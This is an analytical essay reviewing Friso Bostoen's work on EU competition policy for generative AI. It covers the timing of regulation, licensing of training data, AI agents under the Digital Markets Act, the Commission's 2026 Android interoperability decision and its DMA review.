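The argument for acting early draws on the history of search. Google became dominant in the early 2000s, but the Commission didn't start investigating until 2010 or reach its first decision until 2017, when remedies were unlikely to work. The same could happen in generative AI. A cloud company could foreclose competing model developers by denying them computing power, or a model developer could change the terms on which applications use its model. OpenAI had already made some start-ups redundant by adding their functions to ChatGPT.

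Van der Veer and Bostoen's best argument for early regulation is that Google, Amazon and Meta were still on top in early 2024, and OpenAI depended on a $13 billion investment from Microsoft. The usual objection is that early regulation may stop newcomers from overthrowing established firms, but if AI mostly improves those firms' products, there is less disruption to prevent. The DMA would also spare start-ups.

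The case for waiting rests on dynamic competition, in which firms introduce new products that force others to respond. Generative AI had revived competition in search, which had seemed settled for years. Intervention could therefore weaken competition both between AI developers and in the older markets their products enter. Small models were also improving quickly. Stanford researchers had built one, Alpaca, for under $600, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

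The authors argued that authorities should study the sector and use existing competition law if familiar problems appeared. They considered it premature to apply the DMA, writing that "at present, the mistake would be one of regulating too early." The DMA grew out of years of cases against platforms, and there were no such cases in generative AI.

That was a reasonable conclusion in February 2024, but two of the supporting arguments were weaker than they looked. Alpaca was cheap to build because the Stanford team adapted Meta's Llama model and trained it on text from an OpenAI model. It showed how much a small team could do while large companies left their models accessible, but the authors warn, when making the case for intervention, that open models may disappear. They also noted that no major AI service had yet met the DMA's three-year user threshold. ChatGPT had been available for three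 years by November 2025, so that argument no longer holds for the best-known product.

Van der Veer and Bostoen returned to the subject that May in *Regulating competition in generative AI* (2024), a longer article in the journal *Concurrences*. They ask whether the market is bound to end up with a few dominant ecosystems (trajectory), when to act (timing) and whether existing law is enough (tools). Separating these questions is useful because answering one doesn't settle the others. Someone who expects concentration might still prefer competition law to the DMA, for example, and a supporter of new rules might want to wait until it is clear which layer needs them.

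The same month, in *Not "big is bad" but "closed is bad"?*, Bostoen, Montero Santos and van der Veer (2024) examined three ways of opening a closed market: separating tied products, requiring interoperability and making firms share data. They accepted that each can make sense in specific circumstances but warned that all three are hard to design and apply. This is consistent with Bostoen's earlier doubts about broad remedies for app stores.

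### The market since 2024

Later developments support the authors' optimism about models more than their optimism about infrastructure. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, report a dramatic increase in the use of efficient open-source models. The availability of such models no longer depends on Meta's willingness to release them, since other companies, such as DeepSeek in China, have released strong models that anyone can download. But Küsters and Kullas also find that computing power is still the biggest bottleneck, and that many of the concerns they raised in March 2024 have come true.

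Meyers and Bourreau are more positive in *More competition in the AI sector*, where they judge competition to be strong, with low barriers to entry and many active firms. They wrote the report for CERRE, the think tank where Bostoen is a research fellow, so it isn't a fully independent check on his view. The two assessments are compatible if entry is easy for companies that adapt existing models or build applications, but hard for those that want to train a leading model from scratch.

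If computing power is the bottleneck, adding chatbots to the DMA would not address it. The DMA already covers cloud computing, and in November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The European Commission (2024) had named chips, cloud capacity, data and technical expertise as possible sources of competition problems, along with how companies distribute AI products.

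Bostoen was an expert source for *With Teams case settled*, an article by O'Neal (2025) on Microsoft's distribution of AI, which the news service The Capitol Forum published on 24 September 2025. On 12 September the Commission had accepted Microsoft's promise to separate its video-conferencing app Teams from its Office software, which ended an investigation into unlawful bundling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Teams Settlement Offer Ends EU Abuse Probe* (2025). O'Neal's article covered critics who accused Microsoft of unlawful bundling again, this time with AI. In the terms of Bostoen's book, their complaint is about tying. If it is well founded, it is the sort of familiar problem for which he and van der Veer recommended ordinary competition law.

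### Paying for training data

On 12 December 2025, Bostoen gave an invited talk, "Putting a price on AI training data", at the University of Hong Kong. AI companies pay some large organisations, such as Reddit and news publishers, for training data, but millions of smaller creators receive nothing. Bostoen writes "we" in his abstract, which suggests that he has at least one co-author, but he names nobody. He doesn't appear to have published a paper from the talk yet.

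Bostoen identifies two main obstacles to a market that includes small creators: transaction costs and the difficulty of setting a price, especially when one side has market power. If a photographer's pictures are worth €5 to an AI company but a contract costs €50 to arrange, the company won't license them. Pricing is difficult because a model needs a vast amount of text but hardly any particular page of it, so the company loses almost nothing if a single writer refuses a low offer and forgoes the money.

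Bostoen proposes borrowing from four bodies of law that have dealt with similar problems: data acts, bargaining codes, the rules on excessive prices and the negotiation of standard essential patents. They differ considerably in what they could do for a small creator.

The EU's Data Act gives users of connected devices rights over the data those devices generate. When a company has to share such data with another business, the terms must be fair and any payment reasonable. The Act also cancels some unfair terms that one business imposes on another. For training data, it offers a model for standard terms and for calculating payment, which would save creators from negotiating everything themselves. But the Act was designed for cases where somebody already has a right to the data, and it is often disputed whether AI companies need permission to train on public material.

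Bargaining codes deal more directly with unequal power. Australia's 2021 code allows the government to make large platforms negotiate with news publishers. If the talks fail, each side submits a final offer and an arbitrator picks one, which discourages extreme demands. Publishers can also bargain as a group. But the code covers only publishers with annual revenue above A$150,000, so it would exclude most individual creators. In 2024, Meta also announced that it wouldn't renew its Australian deals.

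Article 102's rules on excessive prices could, in principle, protect creators from a dominant AI company that pays too little, or AI companies from a powerful rights holder that charges too much. The usual test is to compare the price with the seller's costs and then judge whether it is unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products. This works poorly for a blog post or a drawing, because the cost of making it is a poor guide to its value to a model. The test also applies only to prices that already exist, so it can't create a market where nobody is paying.

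Standard essential patents cover technology that every maker of, say, a mobile phone has to use. Their owners usually promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. In *Huawei v ZTE* (2015), the Court of Justice set out steps for the negotiation, including a written offer from the owner and a prompt counter-offer from the user. Owners can also pool their patents and sell one licence for all of them. Pooling is probably the most useful idea for small creators, because it spreads the cost of a contract over thousands of works. The rest of the analogy is weaker because, unlike a phone maker that needs an essential patent, an AI company can do without almost any single work.

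A study published by the European Parliament (2025) favours a simpler solution, a compulsory statutory licence that would let AI developers use all the works covered and pay a royalty set by a regulator. According to the study, this would usually serve consumers better than voluntary licensing or free use. Voluntary licensing would be expensive to run and would leave out too much material because creators could opt out, while free use would weaken the incentive to create new work.

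A statutory licence removes the transaction costs of millions of negotiations, which none of Bostoen's four models does completely. But creators lose the right to refuse, and the regulator has to find the right price. Bostoen has been wary of that kind of price regulation since his 2018 work on app store commissions. The models he chose mostly let the parties try to agree on a price first and bring in an arbitrator, court or authority if they fail. Fagan (2026), writing about American law, takes a middle position. He would introduce a standard licence only where the content is valuable for training, its owners would otherwise withdraw it, and voluntary bargaining fails.

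Any of these schemes would still have to divide the money among creators. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, points out that collective licensing shifts the problem of tracking and valuing each work to an intermediary without solving it. Equal shares would avoid the tracking but would be small. Dividing €1 billion a year among 10 million creators would give each of them €100 a year, before administrative costs. Payment according to use would be fairer to creators whose work matters most, but someone would have to measure how much each work contributed to a model.

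## AI agents and the Digital Markets Act

Bostoen writes about AI agents with Jan Krämer, a professor of information systems at the University of Passau in Germany and an academic co-director of CERRE. Their first paper on the subject, *AI Agents and Ecosystems Contestability*, came out in November 2024. It discusses Deutsche Telekom's idea of a phone without apps, on which the user asks an agent for something, such as a trip, and the agent chooses which services to use. App stores and search engines would then lose much of their power to steer customers, and the agent would gain it. But the agent would still need AI models, phone chips, cloud computing, and access to the phone's operating system and outside services, and large platforms already control many of these.

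Bostoen and Krämer looked at seven areas of EU law and judged the DMA best suited to the competition problems. On 3 July 2025 CERRE published their longer report, *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, which calls the law "surprisingly ready". Bostoen had argued in 2024 that it was too early to apply the DMA to generative AI, and he didn't reverse that view. He and Krämer saw no immediate need to speed up the designation of agents and asked whether the law would work once the need arose.

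The article "How Future-Proof is the DMA? A Case Study of AI Agents" followed in the *Journal of Competition Law & Economics*. In its undated announcement, *New Publication*, the University of Passau treats the debate on the DMA's review as ongoing. Bostoen also gave a talk titled *How future-proof is the DMA?* in Brussels on 21 November 2025, so the article probably appeared in late 2025 or early 2026. The article reaches the same main conclusion as the report.

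Five CERRE members supported or contributed to the 2025 report: the French, Greek and British regulators Arcep, EETT and Ofcom, and the companies Meta and Qualcomm. All except Arcep had also supported the 2024 paper. CERRE states that it completes its research with "the strictest academic independence", that these members bear no responsibility for the contents and that the views are the authors' own. Meta and Qualcomm both have an interest in the subject. Meta has an AI assistant but no phone operating system, so it could gain if Apple and Google had to open theirs. Qualcomm makes chips that run AI on phones. These interests are a reason to read the recommendations with some care, but readers can check most of the legal argument against the text of the DMA.

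### Foreclosure of agents and by agents

To book a weekend in Lisbon, an agent on a phone needs the calendar to find a free weekend, the phone's location to choose an airport, a browser or an airline's app to find flights, and a way to pay.

A firm forecloses an AI agent when it controls something the agent needs and shuts the agent out. The owner of an operating system may let only its own agent read the calendar or respond to a voice command. It may also pre-install its agent and make it the default, so few people look for another. A company that lets others build agents on its foundation model could also cut them off. Bostoen and Krämer consider the operating system the most likely bottleneck, because agent developers could still choose among several leading models.

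Foreclosure by an AI agent is a more distant risk. If one agent became so popular that hotels depended on it for bookings, and its developer also owned a booking site, the agent could send travellers there. This would be leveraging, the subject of Bostoen's thesis, but it would be harder to notice than on a search engine. Someone who searches for a hotel can see that Google has put its own service at the top and scroll past it, whereas an agent that books the room itself may never show the alternatives. The risk is greater if the agent is free, because its developer has to earn money from somebody else, possibly the hotels.

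Scholars had the same worry about voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, and it didn't come true. Bostoen and Krämer find it more realistic for agents, which can complete a whole purchase. That seems right, but the earlier false alarm is a good reason to deal with the blocking of agents first, as they do.

Competition law offers rivals only limited help in getting access to phone features. If a phone maker has reserved a feature for its own use, a rival must meet the strict *Bronner* test by showing that access is indispensable. Since the *Android Auto* judgment of 2025, a lower standard has applied to features that a firm developed for others to use as well. A phone maker may therefore face less legal risk if it never opens a feature to others.

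### Finding a category for agents

AI agents aren't on the DMA's list of core platform services, so to be covered they have to fit one of the existing categories. Bostoen and Krämer assume that a service can belong to only one category. The choice of category affects which duties apply.

Several of the Act's categories fit AI agents poorly. An online intermediation service, such as a marketplace, has contracts with the businesses that sell through it, whereas an agent can book a room at a hotel its developer has never dealt with. An operating system controls a device's basic functions, which agents may do one day but don't yet. The search engine category comes closer. To buy the cheapest tickets for Shania Twain's next concert, an agent has to search, in principle, all websites, and the law allows results "in any format", which might include the ticket itself. The authors still find this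 category awkward because agents do much more than search. They think it is more accurate to say that agents use search engines and browsers than that they are either one.

They prefer to classify AI agents as "virtual assistants". The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that processes "demands, tasks or questions" and on that basis gives access to other services or controls connected devices. An agent asked to book a weekend in Lisbon processes a task and gives access to an airline and a hotel. The category also carries suitable duties, because lawmakers treated virtual assistants rather like operating systems, as software on which other services depend.

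Lawmakers probably had something simpler than AI agents in mind when they added the virtual assistant category, since the Commission was then studying voice assistants like Alexa. Bostoen and Krämer give the definition's wording more weight than this history because lawmakers settled it in closed negotiations and published no reasons for it.

The DMA's Annex, which explains how to count users, causes a more practical problem. For virtual assistants, the only business users it counts are developers who have made their software work with the assistant. A hotel whose website an agent visits uninvited would not count, so even a very popular agent could have too few business users to meet the threshold. For search engines, the Annex counts every business whose website the engine indexes, and the authors think the Commission could interpret the rule for assistants in the same way.

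Jan-Frederick Göhsl, a law professor at the University of Münster, is less confident. In *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI* (2025), he argues that it is "by no means certain" that the DMA applies to AI agents, especially those that conclude contracts automatically. Such agents are seriously difficult to fit into the virtual assistant category. An agent that presents three hotels clearly gives its user access to other services, but one that concludes the contract itself arguably uses those services in the user's place.

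Bostoen and Krämer's best answer is the DMA's definition of ranking, which mentions virtual assistants and applies even if the user receives only one result. Lawmakers evidently expected assistants to make some choices for people, but a court might not infer that they also expected assistants to make contracts. Bostoen and Krämer accept that the definition will fit less well as agents become more autonomous, and they would change it then. Göhsl's doubt suggests that the change may be needed sooner than they expect.

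### The duties applied to a booking agent

The interoperability duty in Article 6(7) matters most to a new booking agent. On an Android phone, Google must give the new agent free access to the same hardware and software features that Google's own agent uses. The duty applies even if the Commission hasn't designated Google's agent and even if that agent is an essential part of the operating system. Google may take only strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system's integrity. The authors expected disputes over this, since agents need deeper access than the alternative browser engines that Apple has to allow on iPhones.

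Article 6(3) would let phone owners remove a pre-installed agent unless it is essential to the operating system. Companies will find it easier to call an agent essential as they build it more deeply into their systems. The same article requires companies to let users change default settings and sometimes to show a choice screen, which asks users to pick a service from a list. A choice screen for agents would be compulsory only if the Commission had designated the same company for both the operating system and the agent. Under this rule, iPhones show a choice screen for browsers but not for search engines, because Apple has its own browser but uses Google's search engine by default.

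Apple might therefore avoid a choice screen for agents by using another company's agent. This is probably the largest gap Bostoen and Krämer leave open. They mention Apple's partnership with OpenAI and Samsung's with Google, which was paying Samsung an "enormous sum" to pre-install its Gemini assistant. They recommend vigilance but propose no amendment, because the DMA mainly governs what a gatekeeper does within its own group of services.

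Article 6(5) bans self-preferencing in rankings. If the Commission had designated the booking agent as a virtual assistant, the agent couldn't favour its developer's hotel site, even when it picked just one hotel. A breach would be hard to prove, because nobody can fully explain why a neural network chose one hotel over another. An authority could repeat the same request many times and count how often the agent chose the developer's site, but it would still have to decide what counts as an unbiased choice.

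Data portability under Article 6(9) would help a traveller switch to another agent without starting again. It applies only to designated services, though data protection law gives everyone a more limited right. Bostoen and Krämer would have portability cover the agent's replies as well as the user's requests, so that people could move whole conversations. Competitors could use those replies to train their own models cheaply, which might discourage investment, but Bostoen and Krämer think the gain for competition is worth it. Article 6(10), which gives businesses access to their data, is less useful because a hotel that deals directly with an agent already has the booking details.

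### Does user data keep the leaders ahead?

Search engines learn from what people click on. Better results attract more users, whose clicks improve the results further, so small competitors struggle to catch up. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright have argued that this effect is weaker for AI assistants because developers train the underlying models in advance and the models don't learn from each user.

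Bostoen and Krämer think agents are different. Agents remember their users' preferences, and developers can use people's feedback to train a second model that rates the agent's answers. Real conversations are also valuable training data that public datasets can't always replace.

Their argument about memory is convincing. An agent that has a record that its user dislikes early flights has an advantage over a new agent, even a more capable one. But this mostly makes it harder for that user to switch, and data portability can reduce the problem.

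It is less clear that a company with millions of users gains a lasting lead from their combined data. The authors cite reasoning models as evidence that feedback matters, but developers can train such models without any users, on maths and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The authors also acknowledge that extra data becomes less valuable once a company has a lot of it. For a task like booking a trip, a computer can check some of the result, such as whether the flight is on the right date, but only the traveller knows whether the hotel was any good.

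### Proposed amendments

Because they expect user data to matter, Bostoen and Krämer want to extend Article 6(11) to virtual assistants. The article currently requires designated search engines to share anonymised data on what people search for and click on. A dominant agent would have to share similar data on what users request and what they do next. Bostoen and Krämer admit that it would be hard to make such data both useful and anonymous. A request for a hotel near a particular clinic on a given date could identify someone even without a name.

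They would also add virtual assistants to Article 5(7), which stops gatekeepers from forcing their payment services, identification services and browser engines on other businesses. Without this change, the owner of an operating system might require an airline to make its app work with the owner's agent, while competing agents would have to negotiate access themselves. The authors mention that Meta had kept Apple's AI features out of its apps. Their proposal would protect Meta's freedom to do so, but it would equally protect an airline with no agent of its own.

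Many agent developers rent cloud computing from large competitors. The authors suggest, more tentatively, extending Article 6(12) to designated cloud services. That article requires app stores, search engines and social networks to offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

They would change the DMA's scope in two stages. The Commission could soon correct the Annex's definition of business users through a delegated act, which is quicker than new legislation. Parliament and the Council could later rewrite the definition of virtual assistant to cover agents that act on a user's needs without being asked. This order makes sense because the problem with counting business users already exists, while nobody yet knows how autonomous agents will work.

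In a 2026 white paper, ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, argues that the rapid rise of AI casts doubt on whether rules like the DMA can last. It argues that AI also casts some doubt on the reason for having such rules, which is that competition law is too slow. In a shorter piece, *The DMA's AI Dilemma*, ICLE asks whether lawmakers designed the DMA for the right market.

If agents let people bypass search engines and app stores, the power of today's gatekeepers could shrink without regulation. But an agent can't bypass them if the phone's operating system prevents it from working properly, so ICLE's argument is weak against the duty to open operating systems. It is stronger against imposing duties on agents themselves while it is still unclear which agents will last. Bostoen and Krämer are also less optimistic than the phrase "surprisingly ready" suggests, since they conclude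 that today's gatekeepers will probably keep their position despite the DMA.

### Opening Android

In January 2026 the Commission opened case DMA.100220 to specify what Article 6(7) requires of Google when other companies' AI services run on Android. It published draft measures in April (*Commission seeks feedback on measures to ensure interoperability with Google's Android*, 2026) and announced a binding decision on 16 July (*Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

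The decision covers 11 features, which according to the European Commission concern starting an assistant, letting it gather information from apps, sensors or the screen and carry out tasks, and giving it enough computing resources, including Google's own on-device models. With the user's consent, a competing agent could then take a spoken request for a weekend in Lisbon, check the calendar and fill in the booking in an airline's app. Google must include most of the changes in Android 18 by 1 August 2027, according to BTW Media.

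Google warned of a security catastrophe, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*. Apple (2026) had also objected to the draft measures, partly because voice activation could record people by accident. Both companies have an interest in protecting their own assistants, but a hijacked agent that can read the screen and act in a banking app could do real damage. The Commission seems to have taken some of these concerns into account. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* notes that the final decision leaves Google's parent company, Alphabet, more control over integrity than the April draft did.

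The case supports Bostoen and Krämer's reading of the law. The Commission applied an existing duty to an operating system it had already designated and didn't need to designate Gemini. There will be little evidence of whether the measures help competing agents until Google carries them out.

On the same day, the Commission specified how Google must share search data under Article 6(11), with a deadline of January 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*. AI chatbots with search functions can receive the data, but only to improve search. This gives agent developers part of what Bostoen and Krämer wanted. Their amendment would also require a designated assistant to share data about its own users' requests.

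### The 2026 review and ChatGPT

The European Commission published its first review of the DMA in April 2026. Many respondents to its AI consultation wanted strict enforcement of the existing rules, many others wanted amendments, and a smaller group, including gatekeepers, urged caution. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) largely favours enforcement for now. The Commission said it would monitor whether it should designate some AI services as virtual assistants or open an investigation into adding a new category. No company had notified it of a virtual assistant that met the thresholds.

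The Commission, like Bostoen and Krämer, treats "virtual assistant" as a possible category for AI services. But the review did not take up their proposed changes to Article 5(7), the Annex or the definition of virtual assistant. Their cloud proposal has better prospects, because in November 2025 the Commission began an investigation into whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing. The investigation is due to take 18 months, after which the Commission may propose changes.

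The review also mentions that messaging services may shut out other companies' agents, a problem the authors had raised only in a footnote. After Meta banned AI providers from reaching users through WhatsApp, the Commission turned to competition law, which it uses for new conduct that the DMA's duties don't cover. The DMA therefore covers agents on phones better than agents inside messaging apps.

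The Commission doesn't appear to have designated any AI service under the DMA by early December 2026. On 31 August, it designated ChatGPT under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires large online services to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because of its search function, which had 159.1 million users (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

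That is well above the DMA's threshold for monthly users, although the three-year requirement also applies. The search engine label is also awkward for Bostoen and Krämer, because both laws define a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites. If the Commission used this category under the DMA, ChatGPT would have to share search data and offer businesses fair terms. It would not be subject to the duties on interoperability and default settings that make the "virtual assistant" category attractive to Bostoen and Krämer. The Commission could still argue that ChatGPT's search function and its ability to carry out tasks are separate services.
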